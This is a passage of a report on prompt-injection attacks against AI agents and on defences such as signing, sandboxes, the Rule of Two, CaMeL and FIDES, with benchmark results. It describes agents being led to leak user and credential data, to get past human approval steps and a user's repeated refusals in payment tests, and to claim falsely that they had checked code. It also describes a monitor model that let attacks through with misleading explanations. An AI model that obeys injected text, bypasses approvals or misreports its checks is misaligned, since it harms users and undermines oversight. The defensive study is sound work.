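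The text asked for the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, the agent's name and model, and the address of the project's code repository. It also asked for the agent's task, standing instructions and list of tools. None of this was needed to answer a question about a cloud account. The text told the agent to resend its request with this data attached to an address on the same Alibaba domain. Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, adds that the text promised access to agents that complied and threatened to refuse the rest.

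The developer suspected someone had tampered with the connection, so he repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate. The certificate was valid for Alibaba's own domain, and he found nothing on his computer that could have rewritten the traffic. The text appeared only when a request included the official tool's exact identifying string. He ran these checks only on his own machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud then confirmed it had sent the text.

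The company said the agent's frequent requests had triggered the text, which it called a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It said it would use such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and that the information "will no longer be returned as prompts". Frequent requests don't fully explain the text, because the developer later got it again after a single request. The earlier hour of heavy use may have gotten his account or computer flagged.

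The developer handed over nothing. The Hacker News found no sign that any other agent had complied, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

The certificate correctly identified the sender, but that didn't give the agent a reason to obey him. An agent that trusted instructions from any authenticated provider would have been more likely to disclose the data. Alibaba said its purpose was defensive, but it asked for much the same details that an outside attacker normally lacks. The case also falls slightly outside the five test cases, because an uncompromised supplier sent the instructions deliberately.

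### Software packages and a hijacked publisher

Package registries increasingly publish a signed provenance statement with each release, which records the source code and build process that produced it. These statements are optional on npm, the main JavaScript registry. They can expose an attacker who has stolen only a publishing password or token. *Last week I told you to check provenance*, a post on the security blog *AutoDoc Security Notes*, argues that users could have caught the malicious versions of Axios, a popular package, because the attacker uploaded them by hand, without the signed statement that normal Axios releases carry.

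The same check failed completely on 11 May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of web application components, in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Every malicious version had a valid signature and a correct record of its source and build process.

The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an unsafe setting let the proposed code run inside the trusted project before anyone had accepted it. That code left malicious code in a cache that the real release process later used. When the release process ran, the malicious code took the temporary token that proves the publisher's identity, not a long-term key, and used it to sign and publish the packages. The signed statements accurately recorded that TanStack's own process had run, but that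 process had also run the attackers' code.

SLSA is an industry framework that grades how well a build process resists tampering. The SLSA project's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) argues that a platform at the framework's third level would have blocked this attack, because it isolates builds from each other and keeps signing credentials out of their reach. npm's built-in provenance meets only the second level. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but it concedes that even the third level can't show whether the source code is malicious. It also suggests a simpler safeguard, an alert on releases from failed runs, which could have exposed the attack within minutes because both runs that published the packages ended in failure.

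Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes how the attack reached the company on the same day. Outside investigators found no evidence that the attackers altered the code Grafana delivers to its users.

The TanStack packages carried ordinary malware and no instructions for agents. A signature on a skill or an instruction file would have the same weakness, because it would also depend on the publisher's release process.

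### Tool descriptions and skills

Many agents connect to their tools and receive the tools' descriptions through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *ETDI* (2025) points out that MCP has no built-in way to verify a tool's origin. A malicious server can copy the name and description of a known company's document scanner, and the user's software will list the fake scanner alongside the real one. *ETDI* proposes tool definitions whose origin the software can check.

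A supplier can also pass a security review with a harmless description and replace it afterwards. *MCP-38* (2026) notes that current MCP software doesn't alert users to the change. A signature alone wouldn't alert them either, because the supplier can sign the new description too. The software would have to store the hash of the version the user approved and ask for approval again whenever the hash differs.

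Signing doesn't help if the tool description was hostile from the start. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines descriptions containing characters that the model receives but the approval screen doesn't show. A properly registered tool can use these characters, so the user approves text he has never seen. *MCPGuard* (2025) makes the broader point that signatures and hash checks suit code, while attacks on tool descriptions work through how the model interprets the words.

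Some products now check skills for tampering. Alibaba Cloud's *Using AgentSecCore* (2026) describes a security program for agents such as OpenClaw that does this with a "Skill Ledger". Such a ledger can reveal that someone has altered an installed skill. But if the skill was already malicious when the user installed it, as in the ClawHub campaign, the check passes because the files match the record.

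Few experiments have measured how signing tool descriptions or skills affects prompt injection. The argument for signing them is based mainly on reasoning about which attacks it should block.

### Payments an agent may make

Signing is more useful when users sign limits on what their agents may do, as in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). AP2 is at version 0.2, and Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. Visa launched a similar protocol in late 2025, as did Stripe and OpenAI jointly.

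AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every model as a potential attacker. The user signs a mandate that records what the agent may buy and on what terms, and the shop signs its offer. Before the payment goes through, payment companies check the user's signature, the amount and the payee, and confirm that the payment belongs to this particular purchase.

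Suppose a user signs a mandate for one pair of shoes at up to $120. An injected product description might make the agent choose a bad pair, but it couldn't raise the payment to $500. The protection against repeated purchases is weaker. AP2 forbids the shopping agent to approve overlapping purchases under one mandate, but it permits payment companies to reject them without requiring it. If a hijacked agent made five purchases at $120 each and nobody stopped it, the user could lose $600.

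Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. The attacker was a dishonest merchant who controlled only the description of his own product. The agent ranked his product first in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without the attack. In six of the attack trials, the product clearly contradicted the user's request. All the signatures remained valid. The test was small, with one model and one request. It measured how the agent ranked products, and the user would still have had to approve the purchase.

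At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2026, Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera demonstrated the attacks in *Poisoned Mandates*. They put text in one product description and ran AP2's sample software through to payment. In one attack, the agent got past eight steps meant for a human, including a one-time password. In another, it overrode a user who had refused seven times. Each of the five attacks produced a validly signed mandate for a purchase the user had not approved.

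Without a reported success rate, this shows only that such a failure is possible. AP2's protection depends on the agent being unable to complete the approval steps itself. If it can, the signature records the agent's decision, and an attacker who controls the agent can also control the limits.

### Experiments on signed instructions

Developers could also sign the instructions that a model receives, so that a missing signature would reveal an attacker's text. Few experiments have tested this, and in the two most relevant, researchers tested their own designs.

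*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) wrapped each passage of a model's input in a signed label that stated the passage's source and whether to trust it. Software checked the signatures before the model received the input. Commands and false boundary markers hidden in restaurant reviews succeeded in 260 of 300 cases (86.7%) without the labels and in none of 300 with them.

But today's models can't check a signature, and nobody has trained them to follow these labels. Peh only told the models what the labels meant. The signatures stopped attackers from forging a trusted label, but the defense still depended on the models following the labels. That dependence is similar to relying on the short policy that Reflection added to Beam's instructions, and it could fail in the same way against an attacker who adapts. Peh also did not test text in documents that an agent retrieves for itself.

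Rajagopalan and Rao don't rely on the model's obedience. In their design, the user's request carries a signed set of permissions. Each further instruction that the agent writes for itself inherits those permissions and can only narrow them:

permissions(new instruction) ⊆ permissions(earlier instruction)

For example, a user asks a model to analyze sales figures and bars it from accessing passwords. If a malicious document causes the model to look for a password, the user's ban carries over to that request, and software outside the model blocks it.

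The design also protects the agent's saved history with a chain of hashes. Each new hash covers the previous one, the signed request and the result, so anyone who later edits the history breaks the chain. However, if a tool returns a hostile web page unaltered, that page enters the history with a correct hash.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system caught every attack in a representative set from six categories, with no false alarms. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform they used. Representative attacks are also a much easier test than adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues. The system's mathematical guarantee is more convincing than the test result, but it covers only permissions. If the user has allowed refunds without a limit, a false claim can still increase the refund.

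### Letting only signed instructions trigger actions

Under a stricter rule, the agent would refuse every action that a signed instruction doesn't authorise. It could still use information from a web page, but the page's text could not authorise further actions.

Enforcement has to happen outside the model, as with the payment hold in the invoice example. Software between the model and its tools has to check every request, even if it resembles one approved earlier. The software must compare the tool, the target and any amount with what the user signed, and reject expired permissions. The agent must not have access to the user's private key or the list of trusted keys. Otherwise, injected text could make the agent sign its own permissions.

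Someone also has to translate an ordinary request into exact permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one issue on a code-sharing site. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, but by then the agent has read text from outsiders. If the model drafts the new permissions, an attacker may influence what the user signs.

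The rule would make agents less useful. A developer who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the program's documentation, which he has not signed. He could approve each command separately, but he would do much of the work himself and might start approving commands without reading them. He could sign a broad permission to run any command, but that would have allowed the agentjacking attack. The rule suits repetitive work with a few predictable actions, such as paying known suppliers, far better than it suits open-ended research or programming.

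Even when a rule is perfectly enforced, an agent can still cause harm within its permitted task. An agent with signed permission to summarise an inbox can leave out a message about a deadline. An agent with permission to pay an invoice may take the wrong account number from an unsigned email, unless the permission specifies the account or the software tracks which data came from outsiders.

### Signing in the five test cases

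These judgements are mostly inferred from how signatures work, since so few people have tested them against injection:

| Test case | What signing can stop | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's web page | Changes to the page on its way to the agent, and false copies if software compares the domain with the real one | Anything the site's owner writes |
| A stranger's email | A false sender address at a protected domain | Mail from the attacker's own account, a similar domain or a hijacked account |
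| An outsider's comment in a trusted service | Changes to the comment after the service sends it | The comment itself, because the service's certificate covers the whole connection |
| A compromised supplier | Impostors, and releases made outside the normal process | Releases from a hijacked process, and instructions the supplier chooses to send |
| An instruction in memory or settings | Files added or altered by another program, if the harness rejects unsigned ones | Notes that the agent saves and signs after reading hostile text |

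Signing helps most with the planted AGENTS.md file. A harness that accepted only instruction files signed by the user would have ignored the one in the Downloads folder, but it would also ignore the files in every public project until the user signed them. In the third case, services could require each commenter to sign their comments. The signature would identify the account that posted a comment, but anyone can open an account.

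### Who can get a key

Anyone can sign content under their own name, so even a lone opportunist can send signed email and run a site with a valid certificate. Signing under someone else's name is harder, but organised criminals can do it. The TanStack attack came one day before the Shai-Hulud code leaked, so it belongs to the waves that Zscaler linked to TeamPCP. This suggests criminals don't need a state's resources to misuse a publisher's signature.

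States have more ways to get a valid signature. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence placed malicious code in a software company's build process, and the company signed the infected updates and sent them to thousands of customers. A government may be able to order a company in its own country to sign something. States can also sustain long deceptions like the one behind the Binance theft, which led the thieves to a token for deploying software.

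Criminals and spies would also use a stolen signing key differently. Criminals who publish dozens of malicious packages at once are likely to lose their access within hours, because many people can notice. A spy who uses the key against one ministry can keep it much longer. But either would need a stolen key only to impersonate someone the agent trusts. Either could use an ordinary email account to attack an assistant that reads every incoming message.

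## Sandboxes, permissions and separation of untrusted text

Document checks and signatures can't keep every hostile instruction away from an agent, because a plausible email from a stranger's own account passes most of them. Other defences limit what the agent can do when the model obeys such an instruction.

### File and network limits

Claude Code normally asks its user before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes an optional sandbox in which the agent can run commands without asking, within two limits:

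- *Files.* A command can read and write in the folder where the agent is working, but it can't change files elsewhere on the computer.
- *Network.* A command can't connect to the internet directly. Its traffic goes through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox, which connects only to approved sites and asks the user about new ones.

The operating system enforces both limits, so they hold whatever the model outputs. They also apply to every program that a command starts, so if the agent runs an attacker's script, the script has no more access than the command that started it.

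Preventing theft takes both the network limit and the file limit. Without the network limit, an agent could read a secret key and send it to the attacker, and without the file limit it could tamper with the rest of the system, escape the sandbox and regain network access. Inside this sandbox, a false error report like the one in the agentjacking attack could still have made an agent run the attacker's code, but that code could not have sent cloud keys to a site the developer hadn't approved.

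The online version of Claude Code also keeps the developer's code-hosting credentials outside the sandbox. The agent sends each request to a proxy, which checks, for example, that the agent is uploading only to the permitted branch. The proxy then adds the credentials, so code inside the sandbox has no credentials to steal.

A successful injection can still do harm from inside the sandbox, so Anthropic's claim that it is "fully isolated" is too strong. The agent has to edit the program it is working on, so an injection can make it add a security hole to that program. The agent may also be able to send data to an approved site that accepts uploads from anyone.

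The command sandbox also doesn't cover Claude Code's built-in tools, connected tool servers or hooks (programs that start automatically at set points), according to Anthropic's documentation. To sandbox those too, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a larger sandbox. Sophos points out that users have to switch on the sandboxes in both Claude Code and OpenClaw. OpenClaw's documentation calls its sandbox "not a perfect security boundary". Researchers have found flaws in agents' sandboxes, as they have in most security software.

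An exercise at Anthropic shows why these limits should hold even when a request looks legitimate. InfoQ (2026) reports that a phishing attack led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the agent's real user, even a model that perfectly separated trusted from untrusted text might still have obeyed it. A network limit would have blocked the transfer unless the address was on the approved list.

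### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

An email assistant can't work inside such a tight sandbox, since it needs both the inbox and a way to send mail. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Vendors usually fixed the cases he collected by blocking the agent's way to send data out. But users can recreate the combination by connecting tools from several suppliers, and no vendor can then block it for them. One tool server for GitHub had all three on its own, because it could read strangers' public reports, read private code and publish proposed changes.

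Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

The third property is broader than Willison's because an agent can do harm, such as deleting files, without sending anything out. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check.

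Meta's example is an assistant that reads all incoming mail, can search the inbox and sends replies. Its developer can remove any one of these three properties. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, though an attacker may have taken over one of their accounts. It could work in a test environment with no real data, which is safe but useless for a real inbox. The practical option for most users is to let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

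The rule applies to a single session, so an agent with long-term memory can get around it by accident. It might save a note from a hostile web page in a session with no private data, then load that note in a later session where it can read the inbox and send mail. For the rule to cover this case, a developer would have to count such notes as untrustworthy input.

Meta also says the rule doesn't cover less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. For example, an assistant that reads its owner's inbox and only writes summaries for them has just two of the properties, but an injected instruction could still make it leave out an important message.

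### How carefully people approve

Meta's rule and Claude Code's sandbox both leave the difficult cases to a person, which helps only if that person notices when something is wrong. Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which users who constantly click "approve" stop paying close attention. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, but the company gives no figure for how carefully people read the requests before or after the change.

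Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) put hostile text in the description of a proposed code change and asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to review it. The agents wrongly concluded that they had inspected the code and found it harmless. All three asked for approval before merging, but the reasoning they displayed repeated this mistake, so the merge looked safe. A developer could have caught the attack by reading the code, but had delegated that task to the agent.

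Having another model flag suspicious actions for human review didn't solve the problem. In a separate test by Choi and colleagues, a monitoring model allowed 94 of 108 attacks that used false data and referred the other 14 to a person. It gave the right reason for only one of those 14, and its explanations for the other 13 would have misled the reviewer.

An approval request is therefore more useful if software outside the model fills it in with the actual recipient, amount or file.

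Some vendors are also asking users to approve fewer actions. Willison notes that in 2026 Anthropic set the Claude Code default for its Pro, Max and Team plans to "auto mode", in which software makes most permission decisions. As people check fewer actions, security depends more on limits that work without human approval.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that chooses the actions without ever reading untrusted text and one that reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts. A planning model writes a short program from the user's request and the tool descriptions. A quarantined model processes any untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where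 each piece of data came from and checks tool calls against the developer's rules.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize his three newest emails and send the summary to his manager. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains instructions for the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages to an outside address.

1. The planning model writes a program that fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends the result to the manager. It has not read any of the emails.
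2. The interpreter fetches the emails and stores them with a record of their origin. The planning model still doesn't receive the contents.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails. If it obeys the attacker, nothing happens to the password-reset messages, because it can't search the inbox or send mail. It can only return text.
4. The interpreter stores that text as the summary and records that it came from the three emails.
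5. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks the rules. The attacker can't change the recipient, because the user named him. A strict rule might still block the message on the ground that the manager had no right to read the original emails, and the user would then have to approve it.

The attack fails because no step in the program forwards anything to an outside address. But the attacker can still influence the summary by making the quarantined model leave out another email or add a false claim, which the manager would then read as coming from the user.

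CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan. If the plan contains a choice, such as replying only when an email mentions a meeting, the text can influence that choice. The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. CaMeL's further rules about data also require the interpreter to record every dependency, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that the interpreter can miss some.

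The guarantee can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and placed an attacker's text in a database of job applicants. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the entire request as coming from the user. The messaging agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. In the researchers' revised design, multi-CaMeL, agents pass outside data through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read.

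### FIDES: labelling data by trust

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planning model choose one action at a time. Each piece of data carries one label for who may read it and another for who could have written it. When the agent combines data, the software combines the labels. For example, Ann, Ben and Carla may read and edit one document, and Ben, Carla and David another. A text based on both then has these labels:

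- Permitted readers: {Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}
- Possible writers: {Ann, Ben, Carla} ∪ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ann, Ben, Carla, David}

Only people who could read both documents may read the new text, but anyone who could edit either may have influenced it. In practice, a simpler second label, trusted or untrusted, is often enough.

Software outside the model then lets the agent take a consequential action only if the decision came from trusted text, and send data only to people allowed to read it.

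In an ordinary agent, the first rule would make the software block the agent's actions for the rest of the task once the model had read a single untrusted email, because everything the model wrote afterwards would depend on that email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planning model and lets it query a quarantined model about the contents.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to read his newest emails and add a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model has the quarantined model check for a request. The quarantined model can return only yes or no, so an attacker can't fit an instruction into its output. If the result is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and the participants, and the planning model passes them to the calendar without seeing them.

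FIDES, like CaMeL, assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Its rules also need correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted in their tests if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels fitted the attacks perfectly. A company would have to work out which fields outsiders can influence. The guarantee also doesn't cover what an observer could infer from which actions the agent takes.

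### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested most of these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. Its attacks are instructions hidden in the data the agent reads.

| Design and source of the figures | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent (Costa and colleagues) | 152 | 84% |
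| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | 0 | 50% |
| CaMeL (*SecureClaw* (2026)) | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| SecureClaw (*SecureClaw*) | Few, but more than CaMeL | 61% |
| SPA without label rules (*SPA* (2026)) | 4 of 949 | 53% |
| SPA with label rules (*SPA*) | 0 of 949 | 29% |

The rows from different sources aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and settings. CaMeL's 30% comes from a rival system's developers, who had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test. The FIDES figures are averages over the four settings with GPT-4o, and they exclude a few attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful.

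SPA, like CaMeL, makes its plan before it reads outside data. That alone stopped all but four of the attacks. Adding rules based on labels stopped the last four but nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

Two other successors reported smaller drawbacks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses a single agent instead of CaMeL's two models. TACIT blocked every AgentDojo injection except one disputed case and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. *Environment Steering* (2026) found that its rules about data movement reduced attack success on AgentDojo by 23.7% and raised task success by 12.7%, averaged across models. Part of the gain in task success may come from agents no longer being distracted by attacks. With Kimi K2.5, which was already nearly perfect, the rules also blocked some safe actions.

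In tests other than AgentDojo, *APPA* (2026) reports no successful attacks on a design that helps the agent recover after a rule blocks an action. Agents using this design completed 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 35.8% to 45.0% for one version of FIDES. The comparison covers only the FIDES settings that APPA's developers chose.

Blocking every attack in a test is stronger evidence of security for these designs than for a classifier, because injected text cannot add a step to a program that CaMeL's planner has already written, however the text is worded. But AgentDojo's fixed attacks are too easy to show how much the newest models gain from these defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of the benchmark with several cooperating agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL and 0.0% with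 multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, but the researchers warn that this does not show it could resist stronger, adaptive attacks.

### Harm within the permitted actions

A sandbox can prevent a program from sending out a key, and CaMeL can prevent an email from adding an action. Neither checks whether a summary is accurate, and neither would have stopped the email assistant in the Gray Swan scenario from marking an urgent message as read.

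The yes-or-no answers in FIDES are too short to carry an attacker's instruction, but a single wrong answer is enough to get an urgent message sorted as unimportant. A developer could reduce this risk by having the quarantined model judge each email separately, so that a stranger's email could affect only its own sorting. That doesn't work for a summary of the whole inbox, because one model has to read the emails together.

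TACIT's one disputed case also involved information that the agent was allowed to pass on. A user asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and the attacker had added a recommendation for a competitor to that hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but repeated the reviews to the user, including the recommendation. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* argues that the benchmark was at fault, since the rules permit an agent to show its user public reviews. But if the user had asked which hotel to choose, the same text could have changed the decision without the agent breaking any rule.

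Choi and colleagues measured how much protection remains when an attacker uses false data instead of instructions. In their version of AgentDojo, the attacker's text made the agent mistake false information for a trusted record, such as the name of an email's sender. The agent still did the user's task, but relied on the false information. With GPT-5.2 and no added defence, false-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ordinary injected instructions.

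| Defence | Successful attacks with false data | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes added to the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent's permission checks | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with its strictest data tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Without its data rules, CaMeL's separation of the two models still let 25.0% of these attacks succeed, because the false data fooled the quarantined model. Adding the normal data rules lowered this only to 23.1%, because a bug lost some of the labels. Deciding the actions in advance stops nearly all injected instructions, but only strict data rules stopped attacks that used false data, and those rules also blocked much of the agent's ordinary work.

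Even under the strictest rules, a permitted source can supply false information. In the Amazon refund case, a label could identify the buyer as the source of a claim but not show whether he was lying.

Agents that work through a screen are even harder to protect, because a rule about clicking can't distinguish a harmless button from a harmful one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. This stopped injected instructions from adding actions, but an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice still got the agent to click through to the attacker's site, because the plan already included dismissing cookie notices. Attacks also got past both methods the researchers tried for cross-checking what was on the screen.

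### What the restrictions cost

A restricted agent is often less useful, but how much less depends on the work. With its rules on, FIDES completed 59% of AgentDojo's office tasks, compared with 75% for an unprotected agent, and 52.5% of its banking tasks, compared with 98.8%. Costa and colleagues found that 5% of the office tasks but 44% of the banking tasks required the agent to choose its actions based on what it read. Many banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to make a payment. Anyone who can write to that file can choose the payment, so FIDES blocks the task even when the file is genuine.

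These defenses should reduce task completion less as models get better at planning. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the stronger o1, the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed rose from 41% to 68%. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most of the remaining failures happened because the agent learned partway through that it needed a step its plan didn't include. A better planner can anticipate more of these steps but never all of them.

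AgentDojo may also understate how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness, because its tasks are fairly predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks that change more as the agent works. On AgentDojo, most of the defences still let agents complete more than half of the tasks while under attack. On the new tasks, all the defences that used GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4o with no defence.

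The version of CaMeL for screen agents was used for even less predictable work. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. When Foerster and colleagues tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 28% of tasks on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. It used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A similar adaptation of FIDES used nearly 30 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step.

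Restrictions can make an agent more convenient. Claude Code's sandbox reduced interruptions because a user who has set firm limits doesn't have to approve every command inside them. Designs like CaMeL and FIDES suit repetitive work whose likely steps the developer knows in advance, such as sending reports or booking travel. For open-ended research and programming, a sandbox with few credentials inside it is the better compromise, although it doesn't protect against false information.

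### The limits in the five test cases

These judgements are inferred from how the designs work and from the tests above:

| Test case | What the limits can stop | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's web page | Theft of local files, and actions the user didn't ask for | A false answer, or a bad choice between permitted options |
| A stranger's email | Forwarding private mail to the attacker | A misleading summary, or a wrongly sorted message |
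| An outsider's comment in a trusted service | A suggested repair that sends keys to an unapproved site | A security hole in code the agent is allowed to edit |
| A compromised supplier | A malicious tool's access to other files and sites, if the tool runs inside the sandbox | Misuse of whatever access the tool needs, or a hostile tool description that reaches the planner |
| An instruction in memory or settings | Changes to settings files outside the working folder, and theft by an agent that obeys a planted rule | Biased advice in later sessions |

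A compromised tool supplier is the hardest case for CaMeL and FIDES because both trust tool descriptions. If the supplier puts instructions in a description, the planning model reads them directly, and the program it writes may include the attacker's step from the start. A sandbox's protection doesn't depend on the description, but the user's sandbox has no effect on the many tools that run on the supplier's own servers.

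Stored instructions cause a similar problem if the harness loads them as the user's own. To prevent this, the software would have to save each note's label with it, so that text from a stranger's email was still marked untrusted a month later. A sandbox would have been a useful second barrier against the AGENTS.md file in a Forever Security customer's Downloads folder. The agent might still have read the file and installed the malicious package, but the package could not have sent anything to an unapproved site. The sandbox would have made no difference if the file had instead told the agent to recommend a particular credit card.
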